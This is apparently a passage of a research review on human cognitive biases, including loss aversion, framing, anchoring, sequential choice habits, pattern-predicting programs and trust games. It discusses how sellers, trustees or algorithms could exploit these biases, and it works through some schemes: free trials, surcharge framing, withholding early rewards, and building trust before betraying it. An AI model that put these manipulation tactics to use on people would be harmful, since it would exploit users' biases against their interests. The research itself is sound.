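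People seem to be loss averse whether they learn the payoffs by trying the options or by reading a description. This weakens another of the critics' claims, suggested by several earlier experiments, that loss aversion fades when people learn by trying the options. Busch and Pachur, in *What Drives Loss Aversion Across Learning Contexts in Risky Choice?*, reanalysed every dataset that allows a direct comparison, with over 430 people in each condition. In most datasets, people gave losses more weight than gains in both conditions. The difference between the conditions (d = 0.14) was too uncertain to count as real.

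In *The case against loss aversion*, an essay reviewing the critics' evidence, Collins (2019) accepts that the case for loss aversion is stronger for risky bets than for ownership and habit, but treats it as an effect that depends on the stakes and the status quo. That seems about right. Both meta-analyses find an average λ above 1 in mixed gambles, but their results don't fit the idea that λ is fixed at about 2 for every decision.

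Even if the critics are right, people may still be open to exploitation. A person with a fixed λ would be equally loss averse everywhere, but if λ depends on the default option, the other items on the page and the amounts someone has just seen, a shop or platform can raise it, because it controls all of these. Small stakes may protect people in purchases of a few dollars, and sellers cannot change the stakes as easily as the layout.

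### Framing

Framing effects occur because the same outcomes can look like gains or losses depending on how they are described. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine that they had received 1,000 Israeli pounds and could choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. In this group, 84 per cent took the sure amount. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In that group, 69 per cent gambled, even though both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

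Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. When they pooled the countries, they found the original pattern in 94 per cent of the problems. Of the 13 pairs of problems that test particular effects, 12 gave the same result as in 1979. The framing effect appeared in all 19 countries.

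Ruggeri and colleagues found that 77 per cent of the effects, measured for each problem in each country, were smaller than in the 1979 original. The reflection effect, in which people avoid risk among gains and seek it among losses, was the least reliable. The replication provides no evidence about the size of λ, because its problems compare gains with gains or losses with losses. Ruggeri and colleagues note that it leaves the dispute over loss aversion open.

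Every participant answered all the problems, so the data also show how many individuals follow the pattern. On average, 47 per cent of answer pairs fitted prospect theory but not expected utility, and another 44 per cent fitted both. A trick designed for the average person would therefore produce the expected inconsistency only about half the time.

In the most famous framing experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance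 that all 600 would. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent of the group told about lives saved and 22 per cent of the group told about deaths.

Richard Klein and colleagues included this problem in Many Labs (2014), which repeated classic psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They found an effect size (d) of about 0.6, roughly half the original 1.1. This corresponds to a shift of a little under 30 percentage points, instead of 50. The effect is real and still large for a change of wording, but forecasts based on the 1981 figures would greatly overestimate it.

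Loss aversion may not be the cause of framing effects. In *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, Composto, Duncan and colleagues review query theory, which explains these effects through attention and memory. According to the theory, people form a preference by asking themselves for reasons one at a time, and the reasons that come to mind first make later ones harder to recall. "Saves 200" would prompt people to think of the survivors first. If so, an exploiter could get the same result by controlling which considerations people think about first, even when no loss is involved.

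### Anchoring

Anchoring is people's tendency to make estimates that stay close to a number they have just considered. In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment that used a wheel of fortune to produce a number. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

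Many Labs repeated a later version of the anchoring experiment, with four questions. For example, before estimating the distance from San Francisco to New York, half the participants read that it is more than 1,500 miles and the other half that it is less than 6,000 miles. Few findings in psychology have replicated as well. Effect sizes (d) ranged from about 1.2 to 2.4, all larger than the original study's 0.93.

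These questions favour a large anchoring effect, though, because few people know the distance and a statement from the experimenter is a reasonable hint about it, like the surgeon's choice of words. Such hints can't fully explain anchoring, since the number from the wheel was not a hint, but they may account for some of the effect's size.

The evidence that anchoring changes what people will pay is weaker. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found that random numbers had very weak effects on how people valued ordinary goods and no effect on how they valued simple lotteries. People have some idea of what they would pay for a familiar product, so an irrelevant number affects their valuation less. A seller can expect anchors to have more effect on things that customers rarely buy and can't easily compare.

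### The endowment effect

People often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class and let them trade with the other half. Since the mugs were handed out at random, about half of the 22 should have changed hands. Between one and four did in each of four rounds of trading. The median owner wanted about $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

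The ratio is close to 2, and many economists read it as λ for goods, reasoning that the owner counts giving up the mug as a loss and the buyer counts getting it as a gain. Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt (2014) pooled studies of such gaps and found that selling prices were on average about three times buying prices, across goods from household items to environmental protection. The gap is therefore well established, but loss aversion has not been established as its cause, and Collins lists inertia among the rival explanations. Brown and colleagues left these studies out of their meta-analysis because most measured the two prices without trying to estimate λ.

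The endowment effect cannot be used as a money pump. If someone would pay at most $2.50 for a mug but would not sell it for less than $5.25, a trader who sold her the mug and bought it back would lose money. If she is making a mistake, it is that she trades too little. To profit from her, a seller has to let her have the mug first and ask for payment later.

### What a moved reference point is worth

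A free trial does this. Suppose Maya, who has never used a particular music service, values it at $10 a month and treats its price as ordinary spending. She would pay up to $10. The company gives her a free month, after which she has come to regard the service as hers. Cancelling now counts as a loss, so she would pay up to $10 × λ to avoid it:

| λ | Most she would pay after the trial | Increase due to the trial |
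|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | $22.50 | $12.50 |
| 1.96 | $19.60 | $9.60 |
| 1.31 | $13.10 | $3.10 |

The company's extra revenue depends on λ − 1. If the typical customer has a λ of 1.7, the increase is $7, and a customer whose λ is 1 will pay no more than before. The disagreement between the two meta-analyses is therefore more important than it looks. Their estimates of λ differ by a third, but the trial is worth only about a third as much to the company if the lower one is right.

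Wording alone can move a reference point. A shop may charge $100 with a $3 surcharge for paying by card, or $103 with a $3 discount for paying cash. The prices are identical, but a card user who sees a surcharge counts the $3 as a loss. If λ, the weight of losses relative to gains, is 1.96, that loss weighs as much as a gain of $5.88, and if λ is 1.31, as much as a gain of $3.93. A shop that wants people to use cards would therefore advertise the cash discount.

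These sums apply the λ estimated from gambles to shopping, which the experiments on gambles cannot justify. They also assume that a month is long enough for Maya to think of the service as hers, and that she doesn't foresee this. If she does, she can set a reminder to cancel, as the sophisticated customer would in the models of present bias.

It is also unclear whether Maya is worse off. If the company charges $15, she pays $5 more than the service was worth to her before the trial, but less than it is worth to her now. Calling this exploitation assumes that her earlier judgement was the right one. That assumption is easier to defend if she hardly uses the service than if she has discovered that she loves it.

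Prospect theory can also guide a program directly. In *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019) designed an algorithm that exploits the curvature of the value function and people's distorted sense of probability, but not loss aversion. It spreads a limited resource over a set of places so that an opponent earns as little as possible while expecting more. They apply it to assigning police patrol hours against opportunistic criminals. The opponent in their work is a formula, which assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to how good the action looks to them.

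Wu and colleagues first illustrate the bias without any optimisation, using two actions. One has an expected reward of 2.3 but looks like 2.07 to a biased person, and the other has an expected reward of 2.5 but looks like 1.86. Under their choice rule, the biased person picks the worse action 52.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for someone who follows the same rule but sees the true rewards. This lowers the biased person's average reward by only about 0.4 per cent. An algorithm that arranges the rewards could widen that gap, but only to the extent that real people choose as the formula predicts.

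## Experiments on repeated choices and random sequences

A seller has one chance to frame a single gamble, but someone who opens the same app every day makes hundreds of similar choices, and the order of those choices can also reveal habits. A sequential dependency occurs when earlier choices or outcomes influence the next choice even though the task gives no reason for them to. For example, a roulette player might avoid red because it has just come up, even though earlier spins don't affect the next one.

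People tend to repeat what they have just done, but they switch too often when they are trying to be random. Exploiting either habit therefore requires knowing which one applies to the task.

### Repetition and alternation

People react faster when events continue a recent pattern. *Trial-by-Trial Changes in a Priori Informational Value of External Cues* reports an experiment on auditory attention in which participants responded faster to a repeated location if the previous trial had also been a repetition, and faster to a changed location if the previous trial had been a change. The paper describes this alternation effect as rather small.

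Reaction times show what people expect, but not what they choose. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, tested whether people come to favour an action simply because they have done it before. In each trial, the 70 participants had six seconds to move a character four steps across a grid and finish as close as possible to a target score. One highlighted route, the default, always gave the same expected score while the target changed. It was among the best routes in 44 per cent of the 320 trials. The default was equally rewarding in both halves of the experiment, so choosing it more often in the second half would suggest a repetition bias.

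The main behavioural tests were inconclusive. Participants took the default route in 53.3 per cent of trials in the first half and 55.2 per cent in the second, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Two secondary measures did change, with participants more often beginning with the default's opening moves and using fewer different routes (an average of 15.3, down from 16.9). But those who most cut the number of routes they used also tended to improve their scores most, so they may simply have learned which routes were good.

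The support for a repetition bias came from modelling. In the model that Legler and colleagues favour, the probability of choosing a route is proportional to

(expected reward)^β × (α + n)

where n is how often the person has already used the route, β is the influence of reward, and α sets how much repetition matters. If α is 1.1, ten uses make a route about ten times as likely as an unused one with the same expected reward. If α is 100, they make it only 1.1 times as likely.

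Across the whole group, this model predicted choices better than three models without a repetition term. But it was the best model for only 27 of the 70 participants, while a model based on reward alone was best for 28. Those 27 used the default more in the second half (51.6 per cent, up from 46.2), but they were identified from the same choices, so the increase is weak confirmation. A later study, *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, reports a clearer effect of repetition on preferences. The bias is probably real for some people, but an AI system trying to exploit it could not count on everyone having it.

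### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift is the habit of repeating a choice that has just been rewarded and switching away from one that has not. In *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*, participants learned when to press a button and when to hold back, and were more likely to repeat their last choice after a win than after a loss.

When people don't know the payoffs, this is a crude way of learning them. Suppose one button pays on 70 per cent of presses and another on 30 per cent. Someone who follows the rule strictly leaves the good button after 30 per cent of presses and the bad one after 70 per cent, so in the long run she presses the good button 70 per cent of the time and wins on 58 per cent of presses. Pressing at random would win on 50 per cent of presses, and always pressing the good button would win on 70 per cent.

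People playing rock, paper, scissors tend to repeat a choice after winning and switch after losing. This habit doesn't help against an opponent who plays at random, and an observant opponent can exploit it. Incentives may also affect the two halves of the habit differently. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* reports that, in an earlier experiment, changing the value of a win altered how often players stayed after winning, but not how often they switched after losing.

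### Expecting a streak to end or continue

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random outcome becomes less likely because it has just occurred. Rachel Croson and James Sundali (2005) studied videotapes of roulette players in a casino. The players' bets showed little sign of the fallacy after short streaks. But once an outcome had come up five times in a row, about two-thirds of the relevant bets were against that outcome.

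The hot-hand belief is the opposite expectation, that a run of successes will continue. Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer (2004) found both beliefs in the same people. Their participants predicted the colours on a simulated roulette wheel, so both the colours and the successes were random. After a run of one colour they tended to expect the other, but after a run of correct predictions they became more confident about the next one.

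The hot-hand belief in basketball may be correct. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky (1985) reported that 91 of 100 fans thought a player was more likely to score after two or three successful shots than after two or three misses. However, players on one professional team scored on 46 per cent of shots after three hits and 56 per cent after three misses. For three decades the belief was the standard example of people seeing patterns in random sequences.

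Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo (2018) then found a flaw in the method. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times and notes what share of the tosses that follow a head are also heads. Six of the eight possible sequences have at least one such toss:

| Sequence | Share of heads after a head |
|---|---|
| HHH | 1 |
| HHT | ½ |
| HTH | 0 |
| HTT | 0 |
| THH | 1 |
| THT | 0 |

The average share is 5/12, or 42 per cent, although the coin is fair. A player whose chance of hitting never changed would therefore look slightly "cold" after a hit. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this in the original study's shooting experiment, they found evidence of a hot hand. Fans may still exaggerate the hot hand, but believing in it is clearly an error only where skill plays no part, as in predicting roulette.

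### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for the same error in three groups of professionals: American asylum judges, loan officers in India and baseball umpires. In all three groups, a yes made another yes less likely. If cases arrive in an order unrelated to their merits, one decision should not help to predict the next.

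Asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse a case if they had granted the previous one. Umpires were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a pitch a strike after calling the last one a strike. The baseball evidence is particularly useful because cameras record where each pitch went, so researchers can check whether the call was correct.

The effect was stronger after longer streaks, among less experienced decision-makers, when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and when incentives for accuracy were weaker. Chen and colleagues think the gambler's fallacy explains it best, but they could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which an average application looks worse because a strong one came just before it.

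Under either explanation, someone who controlled the order of cases could benefit by placing a favoured application after a refusal, which would raise its chance of approval by a few percentage points. The study shows that the pattern persists when the stakes are real, but not that anyone can use it to steer professionals, because nobody in these settings was trying to.

### Habits suited to a changing world

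Angela Yu and Jonathan Cohen (2008) argued that many sequential effects come from sound reasoning based on a wrong assumption about the world. In their model, a person watches a series of events, each of which repeats the previous one or differs from it. She believes that the chance of a repetition stays the same from one trial to the next with probability α, and otherwise takes a new value at random. She updates her estimate of this chance by Bayes' rule after each event.

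Suppose an observer believes that the chance of a repetition stays the same from one trial to the next with probability α = 0.75, so she expects it to change about once every four trials. She also assumes that any new value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. (Yu and Cohen estimated α at 0.77 from reaction times.) After three repetitions in a row, she puts the chance of another at about two-thirds, however long she has been watching. Someone who knows that the chance is fixed, and has seen 50 repetitions in 100 trials, raises his estimate only from 50 to 51 per cent after three more. If the chance really does change, she is right to forget old evidence, because relying on it would make her slow to notice the change. In a laboratory where the chance never changes, forgetting old evidence makes her expectations swing for no reason.

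The same model can describe a choice between two slot machines. *Altered Statistical Learning and Decision-Making in Methamphetamine Dependence* used it this way, assuming that players think payout rates can change without warning, although the rates in its task were fixed.

A rival explanation is that people forget because precise beliefs take effort to maintain. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, participants predicted random binary outcomes with fixed probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent. Their predictions kept drifting towards recent events. A model in which precision takes effort reproduced this drift and a smaller-scale pattern in which predictions moved away from certain past events.

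Telling people that the odds are fixed should help if they wrongly assume that the odds are changing, but it may help very little if the problem is memory. Under either explanation, someone who chooses the most recent events a person sees has some control over what she expects next.

### The hot stove effect

Jerker Denrell and James March (2001) named the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. People who have bad luck with a good option tend to stop choosing it, so they never find out that it is good. When they have good luck with an option, they keep choosing it, and further experience corrects their optimism.

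Suppose 100 people can choose between A, which always pays $4, and B, which pays $10 or nothing with equal probability. B is better because it pays $5 on average. They know what A pays but have to learn what B pays by trying it. Each person tries B once, estimates its value as the average of its payments so far, and keeps choosing it as long as that estimate is at least $4.

On the first try, about 50 people get nothing. They put B's worth at zero and switch to A for good. The other 50 try B again, after which the group's estimates are:

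| Payments from B | People | Estimate of B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 | $0 |
| $10, then $0 | 25 | $5 |
| $10, then $10 | 25 | $10 |

The average estimate is now $3.75, though B is worth $5. If everyone had tried B twice, the average would have been $5. More people leave after bad luck on later tries, and about 72 of the 100 will have abandoned B by their twentieth try. Each of them gives up an average of $1 on every later choice.

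These people avoid B because their own choices keep them from seeing the evidence in its favour. An observer might conclude that they dislike risk or are loss averse, though the example assumes neither preference. Giving up on B can be reasonable for a person with few choices left, who may not have time to make up what they lose by exploring.

Anyone who controls when rewards arrive can cause the bad luck deliberately. If B gives no reward on everyone's first try, all 100 people abandon it, and the designer can then assign it any number of rewards without anyone receiving them. Steering algorithms in reward-learning experiments can use this method. It fails if people can see what the option they rejected would have paid, or if they have a reason to try it again.

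### Random sequences and guessing machines

An opponent could not predict the choices of someone who chose at random, but most people are bad at choosing randomly. *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) summarises earlier findings that when people make up a sequence of coin tosses, they make the numbers of heads and tails too equal, include too few runs of the same result and alternate too often.

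Chen and colleagues illustrated this in lecture slides with two sequences of 21 tosses:

- Typical of what people imagine: THTHTTHTHHTTHTTHHTHTT
- Real: THTHTHHHHHTHHTTTTTHHT

The imagined sequence switches sides on 14 of 20 opportunities and never has the same side more than twice in a row. The real one switches on 10 of 20 and has two runs of five. Someone who always bet on a switch would be right 70 per cent of the time with the imagined sequence and 50 per cent with the real one.

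Engineers at Bell Labs built machines to exploit such habits in the early 1950s. David Hagelbarger's machine played a version of matching pennies, in which the player picks one of two options and the machine wins if it picks the same one. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3 per cent, a small advantage but far more than luck would plausibly produce over so many rounds.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine. It sorted the player's recent history into eight situations, according to whether he had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had repeated or changed his choice between them. For each situation, it stored what he had done next on the last two occasions. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. Shannon and Hagelbarger connected their machines to play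 against each other for a few hours, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45.

People can learn to be less predictable. Brockbank and Vul cite a 1986 experiment by Allen Neuringer in which, after repeated feedback, participants produced sequences that matched a computer's on the measures they had been shown. People also choose more randomly when playing against someone than when asked for a random sequence. Professional tennis players vary the direction of their serves well, but Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) found that they still switch direction a little too often.

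### Rock, paper, scissors against a program that learns

In rock, paper, scissors, a player who correctly predicts the opponent's next move can always beat it. If both players choose at random, each should win a third of the rounds, and the remaining third should be draws. Over 300 rounds, their win totals would typically differ by around 14.

In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), 52 students each played 300 rounds against a program and were paid for wins and draws. The program combined several simple predictors. One predicted the player's next move from what had usually followed their last move, another from what had usually followed their last two moves, and so on up to five or ten. In each round, the program used the predictor that had done best over the previous five or ten rounds.

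The program beat more than 95 per cent of the students. Against one of them it won 198 of 300 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47, but its usual margin was far smaller. In the group of 11 who faced the ten-predictor version, it finished about 36 wins ahead on average. If a third of the rounds were draws, it would have won 39 per cent of rounds and lost 27 per cent. The students chose each move almost equally often, with a slight preference for rock, so the program was mostly exploiting the order of their moves.

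The best predictor varied between people. Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021), in *Rock-paper-scissors play*, likewise found that people playing each other were close to random overall, but individuals followed different cycles. A group can therefore look random even when many of its members are predictable. Even so, the results from Wang and colleagues don't show that elaborate adaptation was necessary, because the predictor that used the last four moves would have led those 11 students by about 48 on average, assuming they had made the same moves against it.

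Brockbank and Vul tested which habits people can correct. They had each of 194 students play 300 rounds against one of eight programs, each of which tracked one kind of pattern. The simplest kept three counts, such as how often the player repeated a move or changed to the one that would beat it. The most complex kept 27, covering combinations of earlier moves and results.

People beat the simplest programs. One lost to 17 of its 21 opponents and another to 22 of 26, probably because a program that always counters a player's most common habit is easy to predict. The three most complex programs won reliably. Against the two strongest, only 4 of 20 people and 4 of 26 people finished level or ahead. Average margins across the eight programs ranged from roughly 50 wins behind to 50 ahead. The program designed to catch win-stay, lose-shift finished level, so people can apparently suppress that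 habit when it makes them lose.

The students received course credit rather than money, but their reported effort did not differ between programs. The programs were best at exploiting the habits that people had shown most strongly in *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, an earlier experiment with human pairs.

People have similar limits when they are the ones looking for patterns. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), Brockbank and Vul also tested people against programs with fixed habits. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, reanalysed the results for 218 participants, whose opponents followed their pattern 90 per cent of the time:

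| What the program's next move depended on | People's win rate |
|---|---|
| One previous move (four programs) | 57.9–66.5% |
| The last result (two programs) | 39.7% and 41.3% |
| The last result and the program's last change of move | 34.1% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

Cross and colleagues then gave the task to an agent built on a language model, which proposed and tested guesses about its opponent. Like people, it did well against most of the simple programs and poorly against the complex ones. When the researchers described the opponent's strategy to it, the agent won over 80 per cent of rounds against six of the seven programs. Its main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right pattern. If people have the same difficulty, a warning that names the pattern could protect them better than a general warning that someone is exploiting their habits, but Cross and colleagues did not try describing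 the strategy to people.

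## Experiments on trust between investor and trustee

Most dealings between people, or between a customer and a company, can leave both sides better off, but only if one of them takes the risk of going first. Economists study this risk with the trust game, in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to give back.

### The original experiment

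Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced the game with 32 pairs of students. Each student received $10. The investor could send any part of hers to an anonymous trustee in another room, and the experimenters tripled whatever she sent. Each pair played once, and even the experimenters could not tell who had made which decision, so no one's choices could affect their reputation or lead to punishment.

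If both players care only about their own money, the trustee keeps everything he receives, because he gains nothing by returning it. The investor foresees this and sends nothing. Each ends up with $10, although they would have had $40 between them if she had sent everything.

Hardly any investors played this way. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching page on the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 investors sent something. The average amount sent was $5.16, and five sent the full $10. Trustees' choices varied much more. Of the 28 who were sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and about as many returned more than the investor had sent. On average, investors got back about 50 cents less than they had sent.

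Another 28 pairs saw a summary of these results before they played. On average, their investors sent only slightly more ($5.36) but got back $6.46, a profit of $1.10. The amounts returned also correlated more strongly with the amounts sent. The rise in returns was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so the evidence for it is weak.

### What the replications found

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, investors sent 50 per cent of their money and trustees returned 37 per cent of what they had available, according to the summary of that meta-analysis in *Aging and wisdom* (Lim and Yu, 2015). When the experimenter triples the money sent, the investor breaks even if the trustee returns a third of the tripled amount. A return of 37 per cent gives the investor about $1.11 for each dollar sent.

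Individual studies differ widely from these averages. Johnson and Mislin's *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis with 84 replications, mentions one study in which investors sent 31 per cent on average and another in which they sent 76 per cent. Differences in experimental procedure explained about 40 per cent of the variation in amounts sent and 30 per cent of the variation in returns. According to the published highlights of *Trust games*, investors sent less when they played with a simulated partner or when chance decided whether they would be paid. Trustees returned less when they were students, when they played both roles and when the multiplier was lower.

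Trust in strangers extends beyond students. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran the game with 7,236 people in samples representative of the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the USA. Investors sent 60 per cent on average, and trustees returned 34 per cent. The 34 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 37 per cent above, because it counts the trustee's own 10 units as money available to return.

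### Whether trusting is a bias

Sending money can make sense even for an investor who cares only about money, although theory predicts that selfish players will send nothing. She has reason to send it if she expects to get back more than a third of the tripled sum, and she is biased only if she systematically overestimates how much trustees will return.

Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, offer some support for calling trust a bias. They argue that if people saw the game only as an investment, they would keep making bad investments, and they cite a survey by the economist Colin Camerer in which the average return to trust was around zero. An investor who expects to break even still risks losing everything she sends, so she should send nothing if she is loss averse.

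Investors may want more than money. Kovacs and colleagues also had participants divide 10 units with a stranger who had nothing and could not respond. The amount people gave away in that task explained 13 per cent of the variation in what they sent as investors, more than any other factor, including the return they expected. If an investor is happy for a stranger to have the money, sending it is not a mistake, even if the stranger keeps it. But Kovacs and colleagues asked only one question about expected returns, for a transfer of 5 units, and did not pay people for accurate answers, so they may have underestimated how much expectations matter.

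Another reply is that trusting someone can lead them to cooperate. In *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, Collins and Juvina (2021) point out that when two players have stopped cooperating, neither sees evidence that the other would cooperate. They can resume cooperation only if one of them trusts more than the evidence justifies and accepts a likely loss. Collins and Juvina also cite findings that people with higher cognitive ability tend to trust more, which suggests that trusting is not simply a failure of reasoning.

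The case for a general bias is weak, because investors' average return is close to zero or modestly positive and some investors value the trustee's gain. But a trustee can exploit an investor's habit of trusting even if that habit is sensible.

### Ten rounds with the same partner

When an investor and a trustee meet repeatedly, the trustee can learn more about the investor and has more reason to be generous. Brooks King-Casas and colleagues (2005) had pairs play ten rounds. The investor received 20 units at the start of each round, and the experimenters again tripled what she sent the trustee.

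Suppose an investor with 20 units sends 10 to a trustee. The trustee receives 30 and returns 10, so each ends the round with 20. The investor has gained nothing, and the trustee has all 20 units that her transfer created. She may still feel that he treated her fairly, since he returned what she sent and they ended with equal amounts.

King-Casas and colleagues found that the way one player reciprocated strongly predicted how much the other would trust them next. A trustee can use this pattern to raise the investor's transfers before taking advantage of them. Take an invented investor who starts by sending 10 units. Whenever she gets back more than she sent, she sends 2 more in the next round, up to the maximum of 20. Whenever she gets back less, she halves her transfer. Over ten rounds, the totals are:

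| What the trustee does | Trustee's total | Investor's total |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything from the start | 60 | 180 |
| Returns 40% of the tripled sum every round | 306 | 234 |
| Returns 40% for nine rounds, then keeps everything | 330 | 210 |
| Returns 1 unit more than she sent for nine rounds, then keeps everything | 351 | 189 |

If the investor never sent anything, she would have 200. Being greedy from the start is the trustee's worst policy because it ends the transfers he profits from. His best policy in the table is to return just enough to keep her transfers growing and then take the largest one.

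The table also shows why it is hard to say when a trustee has exploited an investor. The third trustee betrays the investor in the last round, yet she finishes with 10 units more than she would have had without him. She is worse off only compared with how she would have done with a trustee who stayed honest. The fourth trustee leaves her worse off than if she had never trusted him. Researchers have since trained software to look for profitable policies of this kind instead of working them out by hand.

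Real investors are less mechanical, and they tend to send less when they know the last round is near. This is sensible, because a selfish trustee will return nothing in the last round. If the investor sends nothing in round ten, the trustee has no reason to be generous in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People seldom reason that far back, and cooperation in games with an announced end usually lasts until the final rounds and then drops. A trustee who knows when investors typically withdraw would therefore do best to keep the money just before then. Hiding the end date would also help the trustee, because the investor could not tell which round to be careful in.

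### Lapses, repair and second chances

*Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* (Collins, Juvina and Gluck, 2016) cites an experiment by Robert Lount and colleagues in which early breaches damaged trust more than later ones. That makes sense if people have little else to judge a new partner by. A trustee who experiments at the start could therefore lose more trust than one who waits. Because of the hot stove effect, an investor who stops sending money after a bad start may never discover that the trustee has become generous.

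Trustees can partly repair an investor's lost trust. King-Casas and colleagues reported in 2008 that healthy trustees often responded to a small transfer by returning a generous amount, which coaxed the investor into sending more. Trustees with borderline personality disorder did this less often, and cooperation with them tended to break down.

When partners they trust disappoint them, investors also become more willing to try others. Collins and Juvina gave people 40 points a round to divide between themselves and three programmed partners, who received four times what they were sent. For the first 70 rounds, all three partners returned three times the amount sent, but one was always available and the other two only sometimes. The partners then returned only about as much as they were sent. Participants reduced their transfers to partners they had trusted and tried to build trust with those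 they had trusted less. This fits the idea that people who need a partner will take a chance on a doubtful one. The study began with only 44 people, and Collins and Juvina excluded 11 of them, partly because their choices looked erratic.

### Who withdraws after a betrayal

People differ in how readily they change their minds about a partner. In *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning*, Nitschke, Mikus and colleagues (2026) studied 168 people who each played 50 rounds with two trustees. The participants were told that the trustees were people, but both were programs. One trustee returned between 100 and 200 per cent of what the participant sent, and the other returned between 50 and 100 per cent. After 34 rounds, the generous trustee became selfish and the selfish one became generous.

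Before the switch, participants gradually sent more to the generous trustee and less to the selfish one. Nitschke and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's transfers to estimate what they expected of a trustee, how uncertain they were and how quickly their expectations changed. By the model's estimates, people became more certain about the trustee who had betrayed them and less certain about the one who had improved. If this is right, people form a firm view of someone who turns selfish but are unsure whether someone who turns generous will stay that way.

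The participants also completed an interview about stressful events in their lives, such as bereavement, danger and money trouble. Those with more severe lifetime stress expected less from trustees at the start (a correlation of −0.16) and were more pessimistic throughout (−0.28). Their beliefs were also more volatile (0.19), which in the model means they revise their opinion faster when a reliable partner turns selfish. But stress was not clearly related to how much their uncertainty changed after a betrayal.

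People with more stress sent less to the selfish trustee before the switch, but not detectably less to the generous one. They may be somewhat harder to exploit without being worse at cooperating. However, a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the differences between people, so a trustee would probably learn more from an investor's first few transfers than from her life history. The study can't show that stress caused these differences, because it measured both at the same time. Every participant also received the full bonus, whatever they chose.

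### Partners that people know to be machines

People usually cooperate less when they believe their partner is a machine. *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* (Liefooghe, Min and Aarts, 2023) reviews several experiments with this result. In one, a program adapted to its human partner to encourage cooperation, but knowing it was a program made people less willing to cooperate.

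Liefooghe and colleagues tested whether having a person nearby would change this. Their 101 participants played an online game with a yes-or-no choice in each round. If the investor granted trust, the trustee could honour it, which gave both players 20 points, or abuse it, which gave the trustee 40 and the investor nothing. The players swapped roles after every round. Everyone faced the same program, but the experimenters described it differently to three groups:

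| What participants believed | Trust granted | Trust honoured |
|---|---|---|
| They were playing against a person they had met by video | 43% | 34% |
| They were playing against an algorithm, with its programmer present online | 30% | 23% |
| They were playing against an algorithm, with nobody present | 23% | 20% |

Participants trusted the supposed person significantly more than the algorithm with nobody present. The programmer's presence did not significantly raise the overall level of trust, but it may have slowed the decline in trust over the 64 rounds. The difference in decline was not quite significant in the main analysis (p = 0.06) but was significant in the additional ones. The points were worth nothing, so participants risked little by trusting or by abusing trust. It is also unclear whether the programmer's company made the difference, because the group without company had no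 video call at all.

The last column shows how people behaved as trustees. When the program trusted them, participants in all three groups abused that trust most of the time. They did so somewhat more often when they believed they were playing an algorithm, but the differences between groups were not significant.

Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2021) found clearer evidence that people take advantage of machines. In nine experiments, participants played economic games with either a person or an AI system. They expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they returned its cooperation less often and exploited it more, so mistrust does not explain the difference. While a trustee program can exploit an investor's habits, people will also exploit a program's predictable cooperation, apparently with fewer scruples than they would have towards a person.

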